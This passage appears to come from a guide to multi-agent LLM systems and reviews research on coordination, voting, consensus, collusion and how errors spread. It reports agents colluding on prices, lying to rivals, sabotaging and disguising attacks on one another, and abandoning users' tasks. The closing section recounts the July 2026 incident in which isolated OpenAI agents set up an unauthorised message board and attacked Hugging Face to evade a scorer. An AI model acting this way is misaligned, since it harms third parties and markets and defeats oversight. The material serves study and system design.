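Groups often combine these methods. Agents might discuss a savings estimate on a forum, for instance, and then vote on it.

### Leaving results where others will find them

In the shared-state pattern described earlier, agents coordinate through a common store instead of messages. Biologists call this stigmergy, meaning coordination through the traces of earlier actions, and first described it in termites building nests.

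Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, tested whether agents would coordinate through shared memory without being told that other agents existed. Each run had four agents with short arithmetic tasks. In one run, one agent could work out that its half of a calculation was 34, and another that its half was 39. Both had to report the product, 1,326, but neither had the other's half. The other two agents had problems they could solve alone. The instructions described a store for intermediate results but didn't mention that anyone else could use it.

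Both agents in the pair gave the right answer in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 when a second researcher independently rebuilt the experiment. When each agent had a private store, no pair succeeded. The result also depended on a reminder to check the workspace again before submitting. Without it, a GPT-6 Astra agent read another agent's entry in 1 of 50 runs, down from 50 of 50, in both versions. The agents all looked at the store once at the start, when it was empty, and didn't look again after the useful entries arrived.

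An operations agent that reads a shared folder only at the start could miss the warehouse news in the same way. The builder should tell it when to look again, or have the software alert it to new entries. Shared storage can also let agents coordinate when the builder wants to keep them apart. For example, OpenAI's agents used a software cache to organise their attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend separating agents' storage and logging its use.

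Their store recorded a name and a value for each entry but no author. In one run, two agents working on different problems both saved an answer as "eighth_term", and the second answer replaced the first. The first agent then read 77 where it had saved 52. It noticed the error because it could redo the calculation, but the operations agent couldn't check a lease figure taken from a filing it had never read. Entries in the firm's shared folder should therefore include an author, a date and a source.

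Shared files work best when the agents can easily find separate things to do. Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026) describes a project in which 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on one codebase for two weeks, for about $20,000. According to Anthropic, the work was easy to divide while many separate tests were failing, because each agent could pick a different one. When the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, a single large task, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes.

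### Searching for bugs on a shared forum

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments on how agents behave in groups. All the agents were Claude models in settings the researchers built, so the results show what can happen but not how often it happens in ordinary use.

In one experiment, 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit). Each agent had the same instructions and its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), and all could post on a shared forum. The group had no manager. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided which were new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic had independent agents search assigned sections of the code.

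With the model Mythos Preview, the coordinating agents found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens (about 10 per million), and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million (about 3 per million). However, the independent agents had to search each project's core directories, while the coordinating agents could search anywhere and made roughly half of their finds outside those directories. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable per token within the core directories. A rough calculation still gives the coordinating agents about 5 finds per million tokens there, but because the independent agents made only 21 finds, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 5.

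The experiment doesn't show how much the forum helped, because the coordinating agents also chose where to search. A third group that chose where to search but had no forum would have separated the two effects. The coordinating agents built their own tools and concentrated on particular kinds of flaw, and the forum may have helped them specialise in this way.

Only 12 vulnerabilities were on both lists, so the coordinating agents missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents found. A company that can afford both methods therefore has a reason to use both, with some agents following promising leads and others covering assigned sections.

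### Building something together

In the bug search, one agent's mistake rarely spoiled another's work. To test agents whose work was more closely connected, Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours, using a forum and a shared code repository. In one version of the prompt, Anthropic told them only to form teams. In another, it named the kinds of team to form, such as programmers and play testers. In the third, it made one agent the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from that agent.

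According to Anthropic, the prompts made little difference, and all the games were bad. Its charts average the results over the three prompts, so they don't show whether the chief executive had a small effect. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a blog post about the experiments, argues that the agent was chief executive in name only, because it couldn't cancel work, manage budgets or keep a definitive list of tasks. If so, the test shows that a title alone adds little, but not whether an orchestrator that can reject work would help.

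The model made a much bigger difference. Anthropic measured how many proposed changes the agents merged into the game and how much they worked on files that others had written (their code-sharing score). An agent that had written 90% of every file it worked on would have a code-sharing score of 10%.

| Model | Proposed changes merged | Code sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Few, especially in large groups | Agents worked on the same files, but their changes often conflicted |
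| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Most | Low, because agents mostly kept to their own files |
| Sonnet 5 | Most | Relatively high |

In the groups of 80, the Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes and the Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but both groups left most of their changes unmerged. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview prevented conflicts mainly by avoiding shared work. That may be sensible when the parts of a task are separate, but the agents writing the merger report's savings estimate and forecast have to revise them together.

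*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems in much smaller teams. It tested pairs of coding agents on 652 tasks. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same program and could message its partner at any time. The features were compatible but usually required changes to overlapping code. Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent building both features. Across all five models, the average drop in success from working in pairs was about 30%.

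Messages between the agents reduced direct conflicts in the code but didn't raise the success rate. Many arrived too late or were too vague to use. Agents also broke explicit promises and misjudged what their partners were doing, so even a clear message didn't always help. *AgentWorld* (2026) likewise found that more messages didn't mean better teamwork. Of the four main models it tested, GPT-5 Mini sent the most messages, about 44 per task, but had the third-highest success rate, at 36%.

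*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) traces such losses to particular steps in a conversation. It tested 11 models from seven companies on problems where each of two agents saw different information. The pairs did worse than the best result the models achieved alone. They failed to establish shared facts, ask for missing information, combine what they had, or rework an answer before accepting it. Simple changes to the prompt reduced these failures, so not all of them reflect a lack of ability. In the merger example, the builders could tell the operations agent to repeat the lease terms back to the vendor's agent, list what is missing and recalculate the total itself.

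### When one agent has the decisive fact

Peers that have to agree on an answer can debate it and then vote. Debate lets each agent see the others' reasons, but a majority vote counts every opinion equally, even when one agent knows much more than the rest. Suppose two agents have read only optimistic news about a merger, while a third has found a clause that lets the target company withdraw. The third agent will be outvoted unless it persuades at least one of the others.

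Anthropic tested how well groups of four agents chose between two options, such as job candidates or investments. The facts given to all four agents favoured the wrong option, but individual agents also had private facts that should have led the group to the right one. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials. Groups running other models did so in 17% to 36%, which is worse than the 50% expected from choosing at random. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

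*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) examines the same weakness in teams of four agents from different model families and generations. The teams discussed each question for four rounds, then took a majority vote. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 100 questions from each test.

| Test | Vote without discussion | Discussion, then vote | Best single model | At least one member right |
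|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 83% | 86% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 73% | 76% | 78% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 44% | 51% | 52% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 14% | 28% | 29% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 61% | 63% | 73.5% | 79.0% |

Pappu and colleagues report that teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of their best member, meaning whichever model did best on each question. These figures make the teams look worse than they are, because nobody can always pick that model in advance, and sometimes one of four models is right by luck. Compared with the best single model on each whole test, the teams were within two percentage points on four tests and clearly behind only in mathematics. Still, the team usually cost more than its best model and didn't beat it on any test.

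The paper also gives a plausible reason why discussion loses information. In one exercise, agents ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the moon, and only one agent had the official explanations. The team's ranking error was 79% higher than that agent's when it worked alone. Telling the team who the expert was didn't help. In one transcript, the expert explained that the crew didn't need a heater, because they were on the sunlit side and their suits controlled the temperature. Another agent acknowledged this but suggested moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise.

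Teams that compromised more had larger errors relative to the expert (a correlation of 0.55), and teams that deferred more had smaller ones. This exercise used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, which are old and weak by current standards, but the same problem could easily affect a savings estimate. If two agents estimate $100 million and a third, the only one that knows about the forced warehouse sales, estimates $40 million, averaging gives $80 million, which no agent's evidence supports.

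Compromise can limit the harm a bad team member does. When Pappu and colleagues told one member to sabotage the ranking, the result hardly changed, because the others diluted its influence too. In a related test, Anthropic had one agent make 10 to 15 decisions based on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The agent could detect the lying only by noticing contradictions. Newer models generally did better. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

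The two problems call for opposite corrections. If the firm tells its agents to be more sceptical, they may catch a false report but also dismiss the agent that found the withdrawal clause. If it tells them to trust one another, they may accept both the false report and the real finding. Making trust depend on evidence would be better. The agent that found the clause could post the exact quotation with a link, and the rules could require the others to open the link before voting.

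### Reaching agreement, and rules that avoid the discussion

Debate can also fail to end. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave agents a very easy negotiation. Each agent started with a number from 0 to 50, and the group had to agree on any one of these numbers. No agent had a reason to prefer one number to another. Every agent saw every proposal, and the game stopped when at least two-thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds.

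Only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement, even though none included a saboteur. Most of the others ran out of time. The success rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with 16. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller in 15.8%. Merely mentioning that malicious agents might exist lowered the larger model's rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. Both models are small, so current leading models might do much better.

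A single saboteur sharply reduced success in the number game but hardly affected the moon rankings. Much of the difference probably comes from the decision rules. The number game counted as a success only if every honest agent held the same number when it stopped, so one disruptive agent could keep the discussion going. The ranking teams stopped after four rounds and voted, even if they still disagreed. If the firm used peer agents for a report with a deadline, it would need a cap on rounds and a fallback vote.

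With honest agents, a fixed rule would solve the number game in one round: everyone adopts the lowest starting number. Computer scientists also have algorithms that work with saboteurs. In the standard case, they guarantee agreement among *N* agents, of which *B* are saboteurs, if

*N* ≥ 3*B* + 1.

A group therefore needs at least four agents to tolerate one saboteur. The guarantee applies to programs that follow the algorithm exactly. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) found that agents working only from prompts can fail to agree even when the group is well within this limit. Where ordinary software can apply the rule, builders should use it instead of relying on the agents to reach agreement through discussion.

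Rules can also ration a shared resource. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed job queues on a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They started programs that submitted requests 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. With a forum, the agents could have agreed to take turns, but a limit built into the queue would have worked even if some of them broke the agreement.

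A rule is useful only if every agent interprets it the same way. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents with unfamiliar partners, where an arbitrary private convention is of little use. In one problem, the best policy was to reveal information openly and to withdraw if a partner sent only an ambiguous signal. Two smaller models found this policy, while the leading models, which were better at mathematics and programming, had mixed results. The firm and its vendor should therefore write down what terms such as "owned" and "annual savings" mean.

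### Copies that make the same choice

Agents running on the same model often make the same choice without consulting one another. When 30 agents started Anthropic's game project at the same moment, 18 gave their separate branches of the code the same name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When agents were each free to build anything impressive, more than half chose either a program that draws realistic images by simulating light or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects then ran into similar failures, although they could have warned one another.

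Similar choices become a problem when all the agents depend on the outcome. Anthropic also ran a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but everyone loses if they all do it. The agents could talk, yet they settled on the same strategy and all betrayed one another at the same time. The flooded job queue is a similar case, because making frequent requests might help one agent but not a crowd of agents all doing it.

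A standard formula shows how similarity reduces the value of a larger group. If *n* estimates are equally reliable and the errors of any two have a correlation of *ρ*, their average is only as reliable as the average of

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

independent estimates. With 30 agents and a correlation of 0.5, this is 30 / 15.5, or about two. Even a thousand such agents would be worth no more than two independent ones. (The correlation is invented, since Anthropic didn't measure it.)

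Using different models is the obvious remedy, but mixed groups may coordinate less well. Abrahamsson and colleagues report that Hayler and colleagues (2026) found that leading models coordinate well with copies of themselves but poorly with other models. The firm could therefore use one model for agents that have to work closely together and a different one only for the verifier, as suggested earlier. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation makes a similar recommendation for the programs that monitor agents.

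### Prices and collusion

Prices let agents coordinate without explaining their reasons. Suppose several investors' agents want a vendor's archive, and the vendor can serve only a few of them. If it raises the price, agents that need the data less will drop out. The agents don't have to reveal their plans, and nobody has to decide whose research matters most. But the price reflects what each agent's owner can afford as well as how useful the data is, and it may not reflect real scarcity if the sellers cooperate.

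Anthropic tested agents as sellers in a Bertrand pricing game, in which sellers set prices for the same product and buyers prefer the cheapest. Each game had between three and eight agents, all with identical costs and instructions to maximise their own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices.

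The agents matched prices to the penny without communicating directly, by reading a public list. Anthropic describes this as collusion, but matching prices alone don't prove it, because sellers with identical costs would also charge the same price in full competition. Anthropic doesn't report the important figure, which is how far above the competitive level the matched prices were.

Repeated sales make collusion possible. Suppose *n* sellers share a total profit of 1 in every round. A seller that undercuts the others takes the whole profit once, after which competition drives profits to zero. Let *δ* be the present value of a dollar earned in the next round. Colluding is worth at least as much as undercutting if

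(1/*n*) / (1 − *δ*) ≥ 1, or *δ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

Two sellers can sustain collusion only if each values a dollar earned next round at 50 cents or more today. With five sellers, the threshold rises to 80 cents. Collusion should therefore be easier for patient sellers and small groups.

Other experiments, which measure prices against a competitive benchmark, mostly fit this pattern. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), patient agents kept prices 22% above the competitive level with two sellers, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. Impatient agents priced competitively. Language-model agents didn't sustain collusion within 1,000 rounds against sellers that used Q-learning, an older trial-and-error learning method, and the two kinds of seller couldn't interpret each other's signals.

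Models other than Claude have shown the same behaviour. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) found collusion without explicit agreement in a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) reports a pilot with GPT-6-Luna in which the competitive price for two sellers was $1.47 and the monopoly price was $1.93. Three of five pairs of sellers settled on prices between about $1.70 and $2.32, which the researchers counted as collusive.

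The researchers then continued those three markets for ten rounds each. The original pairs stayed in the collusive range in all 30 rounds. With one seller replaced by a fresh agent, both prices were in the range in only 9 rounds, and with both replaced, in only 1. The replacements did not restore competition, however, because the new sellers started above the monopoly price. A regulator looking only for prices in the original range could have concluded that the problem was over.

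Training may affect this behaviour. Anderson notes that Claude models running a simulated vending-machine business lied to rivals and formed cartels. Anthropic attributed this to training for business tasks and for resisting hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when it left that training out of Opus 4.8. But an agent that trusts others too readily is easy to exploit, so developers can't simply train for cooperation.

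### Three agents with incompatible goals

In Anthropic's last experiment, three copies of the same model had to rewrite the same program, one in Rust, one in Go and one in TypeScript. All three worked on the same server, and at first none had been told about the others. Only one version could end up running there. The researchers ran the test 120 times with each model, for four hours each time.

The agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. All the models sabotaged their rivals' access and programs, and some disguised what they were doing. Anthropic classified a run as ending in force if one agent shut the others out, in passivity if all but one gave up, and in a truce if all the agents accepted a resolution.

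With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, so only two or three of the 120 runs ended in force, passivity or unresolved conflict. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended in force or were still unsettled after four hours. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly ended within two hours. Anthropic charts the full breakdown for each model but states an exact share only for the Mythos 5 truces.

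The 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was, because Anthropic counted each run by its final outcome. In some runs, an agent shut the others out before reversing this and agreeing to a truce. The better truces began with an agent realising that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. The agents then removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked for a person to decide.

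In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled their conflict by holding a contest to see which language made the program fastest. The Rust agent proposed measures that looked neutral but would probably favour Rust, and the other two agents accepted defeat and abandoned their assignments. *The Agents Called a Truce* points out that two of the three users therefore did not get what they had asked for, although they had never agreed to the contest. An agent can agree to a truce without asking its principal, but it needs its principal's permission to give up the task.

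Anthropic says that behaviour in a real deployment inspired the experiment, but it doesn't describe the case. The researchers chose the conflicting tasks and gave the agents enough access to shut one another out, so a company can't use the results to estimate how often such a conflict will occur. The results are still a good reason for a company to withhold that access.

### Which of these problems a manager could solve

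A manager could prevent many of the failures caused by nobody having the authority to settle a simple question. It could give each file to one agent, limit requests to a queue and end a discussion that has stopped making progress. The software must enforce these powers, because calling an agent a manager in its prompt isn't enough. The manager may also need all the evidence in one place, since a single agent with all the facts did much better than the groups that voted.

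Managers also create failures, and *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) describes the existing evidence on whether they help as contradictory. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) labelled 1,860 coordination failures in recorded agent conversations. In 884, the group drifted or kept changing direction. In 572, a moderator, supervisor or final step asked the wrong questions or chose the wrong answer. The other 404 came from poorly assigned roles or access. These counts don't show whether groups fail more often with or without a supervisor, because that also depends on how many of the conversations had one.

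A manager is less useful against failures caused by agents running on the same model. It can assign different branch names or spread agents over different topics, but if it runs on that model too, it may accept the same bad plan. The firm would do better to vary the models or the information they receive, and to set limits in ordinary software.

Conflicts between principals are different because there may be no manager with authority over all of them. If one company had asked for all three versions of the program, a manager could have chosen a language before the work began, but if three companies had asked for them, an orchestrator belonging to one would have no authority over the other two. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi agent systems* (2026) accordingly discusses agents under a single organisation's control as a separate case.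 With competing sellers, a common manager would make matters worse, because one manager setting all their prices would be a cartel. Buyers need the sellers to keep competing, and competition law has to ensure that they do.

For the merger report, the firm and the data vendor should settle likely conflicts in their contract. They could specify who may change a shared file, how many requests each side may make, and which person at each company decides disputes. If the vendor's agent refuses to release a lease archive that the filings agent needs, the two agents can look for another source or propose a compromise. If the compromise would leave part of the analyst's question unanswered, the filings agent should stop and ask the analyst.

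## Finding out how failures spread and containing them

The filings agent can follow a good brief, stay within its permissions and still misread a date in a lease. If the wrong date only reaches a footnote, the firm loses little. But the operations agent may use it to decide which warehouses the buyer can sell, and the orchestrator may base its forecast on the resulting savings estimate. The error is then in three agents' work, and correcting the original table is not enough to correct the report.

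### Four failures and the routes they take

Sometimes an agent stops because it crashes, runs out of tokens, waits for an offline database, or writes something that the surrounding software can't read. *MASLab* (2025), which provides common software for comparing multi-agent systems, examined the errors of one system running on a small model. Depending on the test, about 22% to 57% of the errors came from replies in the wrong format, which left the system without a final answer. Current models probably make this mistake less often, but they can still time out.

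If the filings agent stops in a hierarchy, the orchestrator can notice the missing answer and give the task to another agent. If the orchestrator stops, no agent assembles the report, even if all three subagents have finished. Peers can carry on after losing any one agent, but none of them is assigned to check whether another has stopped responding, so they may agree on a report that ignores the filings. In a hybrid, the orchestrator can replace the filings agent, but the operations agent may still be waiting for a direct reply from the old one.

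An agent can also keep working but produce a wrong result that others accept. Suppose the news agent reports that the competition authority wants 20 warehouses sold, when the real number is 12. In a hierarchy, the error goes to the orchestrator, which either catches it or sends it to the other agents as established background. Among peers, both other agents read it at once. Either can object, but as soon as one repeats the number, the other agent sees it from two sources.

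*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes similar cases from forecasting. In one, agents criticised one another's forecasts until a correct minority gave up its view. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. A hybrid adds a risk of double counting. If the news agent tells the operations agent about the 20 warehouses and both report this to the orchestrator, the orchestrator may take one mistake for two independent findings.

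A harmful instruction can spread even if every agent's facts are right. The hidden request for the firm's valuation in the earlier confused deputy example was such an instruction. In a hierarchy, the orchestrator can reject the instruction, but if it accepts, every subagent may receive it as a normal assignment. Peers in a decentralised system and subagents in a hybrid can pass it to one another without any central check.

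A flaw that all the agents share doesn't have to spread. If they run on the same model and it tends to count one-off property sales as annual savings, the operations agent makes the mistake and the orchestrator approves it. Rearranging the agents doesn't help, because peers voting on the figure would approve it unanimously too.

A shared flaw and a spreading error look the same in the finished report, because the agents agree in both cases, but the firm can use the traces to tell them apart. A spreading error appears first in one agent's work, and in the others' only after they have read it. A shared flaw also appears in agents that have had no contact. The firm can test for a shared flaw by blocking the agents' messages and giving each agent the same question. If they still make the same mistake, extra checks on the messages won't fix it.

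### What failed runs have in common

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) contains the best-known classification of these failures, with 14 failure modes in three categories. The study examined seven popular frameworks (software packages for building groups of agents) with the help of six expert annotators, and its latest version covers 1,642 traces.

| Category | Examples |
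|---|---|
| System design | Agents ignore the task's requirements, repeat steps or don't recognise when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | Agents fail to ask for clarification, drift from the task or ignore what another agent tells them |
| Task verification | Agents stop too early, or check the result incompletely or wrongly |

Cemri and colleagues also tried repairs and reported gains of 9.4% and 15.6%, so better design helped but left many failures. They found that systems with a verifier did not always check work thoroughly. The models they tested are now old, so the failure frequencies will have changed, but the categories still help someone reading a trace. The categories classify a failure by where it begins. The firm also needs to find out how far it spread, since an incomplete check of a press conference date matters much less than an incomplete check of the savings estimate.

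All the agents in those systems worked for the same principal. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied agents that worked for different principals, as the firm's and the data vendor's agents do. Using 2026 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, they recorded more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios, including legal work, customer records and contract negotiations. Each agent had private files and tools and could reach the others only by message. They grouped 20 failure modes under finding and using other agents, keeping records consistent, verifying claims, and acting faithfully for the principal.

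Its most important finding about how errors spread is that no agent ever went back to a source on its own initiative to check another agent's factual claim. Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but they didn't reopen the document behind it. One lead agent received quotations from websites and filed them with the comment "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions", without opening any of the sites. Checks of this kind happened only where the procedure enforced them, for example when a program compared two sets of numbers and rejected the mismatch.

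The main agent in Lan and colleagues' system did seem to open its subagents' sources, perhaps because the subagents had cited them as instructed. The firm should still make source checks compulsory rather than leave them to the operations agent's discretion.

Shekkizhar and colleagues also show how one agent's stopping can lead to a wrong result. One agent reported that it had no web access because its browser tool was off, although it could have fetched pages by another method. The others accepted this and stopped trying. Elsewhere, final reports described documents as "not provided" when another agent had them and had not been asked for them. Lead agents also filed their reports before the agents they had contacted replied, and this happened more often in larger teams. In the merger report, "no lease data available" could mean that the vendor has none, that its agent didn't answer in time,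 or that the filings agent never sent the request.

Even when an agent catches an error, the others may ignore it. In one software release, the security agent marked a package as malicious and wrote "BLOCK", but the release agent shipped it anyway. It could do this because the warning was only a message and the release agent had the authority to ship.

Checking the finished result can miss such failures. In a dispute over a service contract, the two sides' agents filed matching settlements of $24,000 that passed all ten checks of the outcome, even though the vendor's agent had disclosed confidential information about the cause of the fault.

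The researchers built these scenarios themselves and relied partly on AI agents to label the traces, so they claim only that the failures occur, not how often. They compared a central arrangement with direct contact between agents in only one group of tasks, and neither was consistently better.

### When a small error grows

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, borrow a model from the study of epidemics to describe how one false claim spreads. Let *sᵢ*(*t*) be the probability that agent *i* relies on the claim in round *t*. The model also needs three quantities:

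- *A* is a table of who reads whom. Its entry *aᵢⱼ* is 1 if agent *i* reads agent *j*'s output, and 0 otherwise.
- *β* is the probability that an agent adopts the claim after reading one agent that relies on it.
- *δ* is the rate at which agents drop the claim, for instance because they check a source or lose track of it.

The probability in the next round is then

*sᵢ*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *δ*)*sᵢ*(*t*) + (1 − *sᵢ*(*t*)) × [1 − ∏(1 − *βaᵢⱼsⱼ*(*t*))],

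where ∏ multiplies the bracket for every agent *j*. The part before the plus sign covers an agent that already relies on the claim and keeps it. The rest covers an agent that doesn't yet rely on it and adopts it from at least one other. If *β* is 0.1 and an agent reads two others that both rely on the claim, its chance of adopting it is 1 − 0.9², or 19%.

While few agents rely on the claim, its spread changes by a factor of roughly

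1 − *δ* + *βρ*(*A*)

per round. Here *ρ*(*A*) is the spectral radius of the table, meaning the size of its largest eigenvalue. It measures how strongly the connections multiply whatever passes through them. The error grows if the factor is above 1, which is the same as

*βρ*(*A*) > *δ*.

Take six agents. In a two-way star, one orchestrator exchanges messages with five subagents. An error can go from the orchestrator to all five in one round, and all five can send it back in the next. The connections therefore multiply it by five over two rounds, or by √5 ≈ 2.24 per round, so *ρ* is 2.24. In a full mesh, every agent reads the other five, so *ρ* is 5. With invented values for *β* and *δ*, the growth factors are:

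| *β* | *δ* | Star | Full mesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.92 (the error dies out) | 1.20 (it grows) |
| 0.15 | 0.30 | 1.04 (it grows slowly) | 1.45 (it grows quickly) |

When *δ* is 0.3, the star tolerates a *β* of up to about 0.13, and the mesh only 0.06. A builder can make either one safer by removing connections, or by making agents less ready to accept claims or quicker to drop false ones.

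To fit the model to real agents, Xie and colleagues gave one of five agents a meaningless codeword and counted how many repeated it over five rounds. They ran each arrangement 20 times.

| Arrangement | Fitted *β* | Fitted *δ* | Agents reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way star | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Chain with some links back | 0.85 | 0.02 | 82% |
| Full mesh | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

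The agents hardly ever dropped the codeword, so *δ* was close to zero, far below the 0.3 in the example. With *δ* that low, the condition for growth holds in almost any group whose messages can circulate. Agents have no reason to reject a codeword, though, so they may drop real errors more readily.

The fitted values also weaken the case against the mesh. The example uses the same *β* for both arrangements, but in the experiment *β* was much lower in the mesh. The product *βρ* was 1.34 for the five-agent star and 1.48 for the five-agent mesh, so failures were nearly as prone to grow in the star as in the mesh.

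The condition does not account for errors that spread in a single pass. In a one-way chain, nothing returns to an earlier agent, so *ρ* is zero and the condition predicts no growth. Yet the codeword reached 92% of the agents in one pass down the chain, and an error can reach the final report the same way. Xie and colleagues describe the condition as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

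### Planting errors in working systems

The same researchers planted a plausible but false notice in six popular frameworks, saying that a data source had moved. In five, every agent came to rely on it, and in the sixth 89% did. In chains, the error advanced one agent at a time. In a star, it spread to the workers as soon as the hub accepted it, and in one framework, LangGraph, it had reached most agents by the second message. Among peers sharing a conversation, it reached most agents within three messages. Several of these groups included a reviewer agent, but this didn't reliably stop the spread.

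This was a harsh test because the notice was in the first agent's standing instructions, which models are trained to follow. The result applies more to a mistake in the firm's own set-up than to a misread news article.

Where the error started made a large difference in the two hierarchical frameworks:

| Framework | Spread from the hub | Spread from a worker |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% |
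| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% |

A hierarchy can therefore contain a subagent's error fairly well, but an error by the orchestrator reaches every agent. If the firm can check only a few things, it should start with the orchestrator's plan and the background included in every brief.

Xie and colleagues then inserted false claims as ordinary messages and checked whether they corrupted the finished work. Bare claims seldom did, but claims presented as company policy or an urgent security fix corrupted 77% to 100% of the results in five of the frameworks, depending on the task and wording. In CrewAI, they corrupted only 32% to 52%, although the figure was close to 100% in LangGraph, which has the same star arrangement. How a framework routes and reuses messages evidently matters a good deal, and a diagram of who talks to whom doesn't show it. In the earlier experiments with saboteurs among peers,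 the damage also depended on how the group reached its decision.

Errors also become harder to remove with time. When the researchers corrected a false claim at the second step, the agents had already produced an average of one round of work based on it. The average rose to 2.9 rounds at the fourth step and 3.9 at the sixth. The measure itself accounts for part of this increase, since more rounds have passed by the later steps. The result is still a good reason to check the authority's demands before the operations agent starts its estimate, rather than when the report is finished.

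### The claim that errors multiply 17 times

People who favour a central manager often cite Kim and colleagues, who estimated how much each arrangement amplifies errors compared with a single agent. Their figures are 17.2 for independent parallel agents, 7.8 for peers, 5.1 for hybrids and 4.4 for hierarchies. The single agent failed on 53.4% of the tasks, so no arrangement could fail more than about 1.9 times as often, and the figures therefore can't be ratios of failure rates.

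The figures are estimates of errors within the traces, not of failed tasks. Independent agents failed on about 63% of tasks, 1.18 times the single agent's rate. The ratio was about 1.0 for the other three arrangements. Error amplification didn't predict a system's success rate once the researchers allowed for the other factors in their equation.

Kim and colleagues attribute the high figure for independent agents to errors that cascade unchecked into the final output, but these agents can't read one another's work, so an error can't cascade from one to the next. A more likely explanation is that the aggregator joins their texts end to end and keeps every mistake. An orchestrator can leave some out. That is a sensible reason to check results before combining them, but it doesn't show that a hierarchy makes the finished report four times as reliable.

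### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a large group of agents developed several of these failures together. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and it started tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened next. METR, which evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research.

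Many of the agents had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible. Some looked for a way to cheat, discovered that other agents were running, and found a way to communicate with them. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board between 8 and 13 July, sending over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

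One agent soon took on the role of coordinator, though nobody had put an agent in charge. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active, and the recipients often delegated parts of the work to other agents. METR looked at 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had at some point received work that originated with the coordinator. The sample is small, so the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. Shutting down the coordinator probably wouldn't have ended the activity, because most assignments came from other agents.

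The agents also acted on a false belief they had formed from reading the research paper on the test. Within hours they had found a general way to cheat, but they thought the scorer would examine how they had reached each answer and disqualify them. Much of their later work, including the attack, was an attempt to get around this check, which METR believes OpenAI hadn't implemented.

Agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but joined in anyway. So many may have joined because they shared a flaw. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, writes that one internal OpenAI model was responsible for most of the activity, while GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5%. Copies of the same model, many of them stuck on impossible tasks, may have needed little persuasion to join. Nobody knows whether a more varied group of models would have behaved better.

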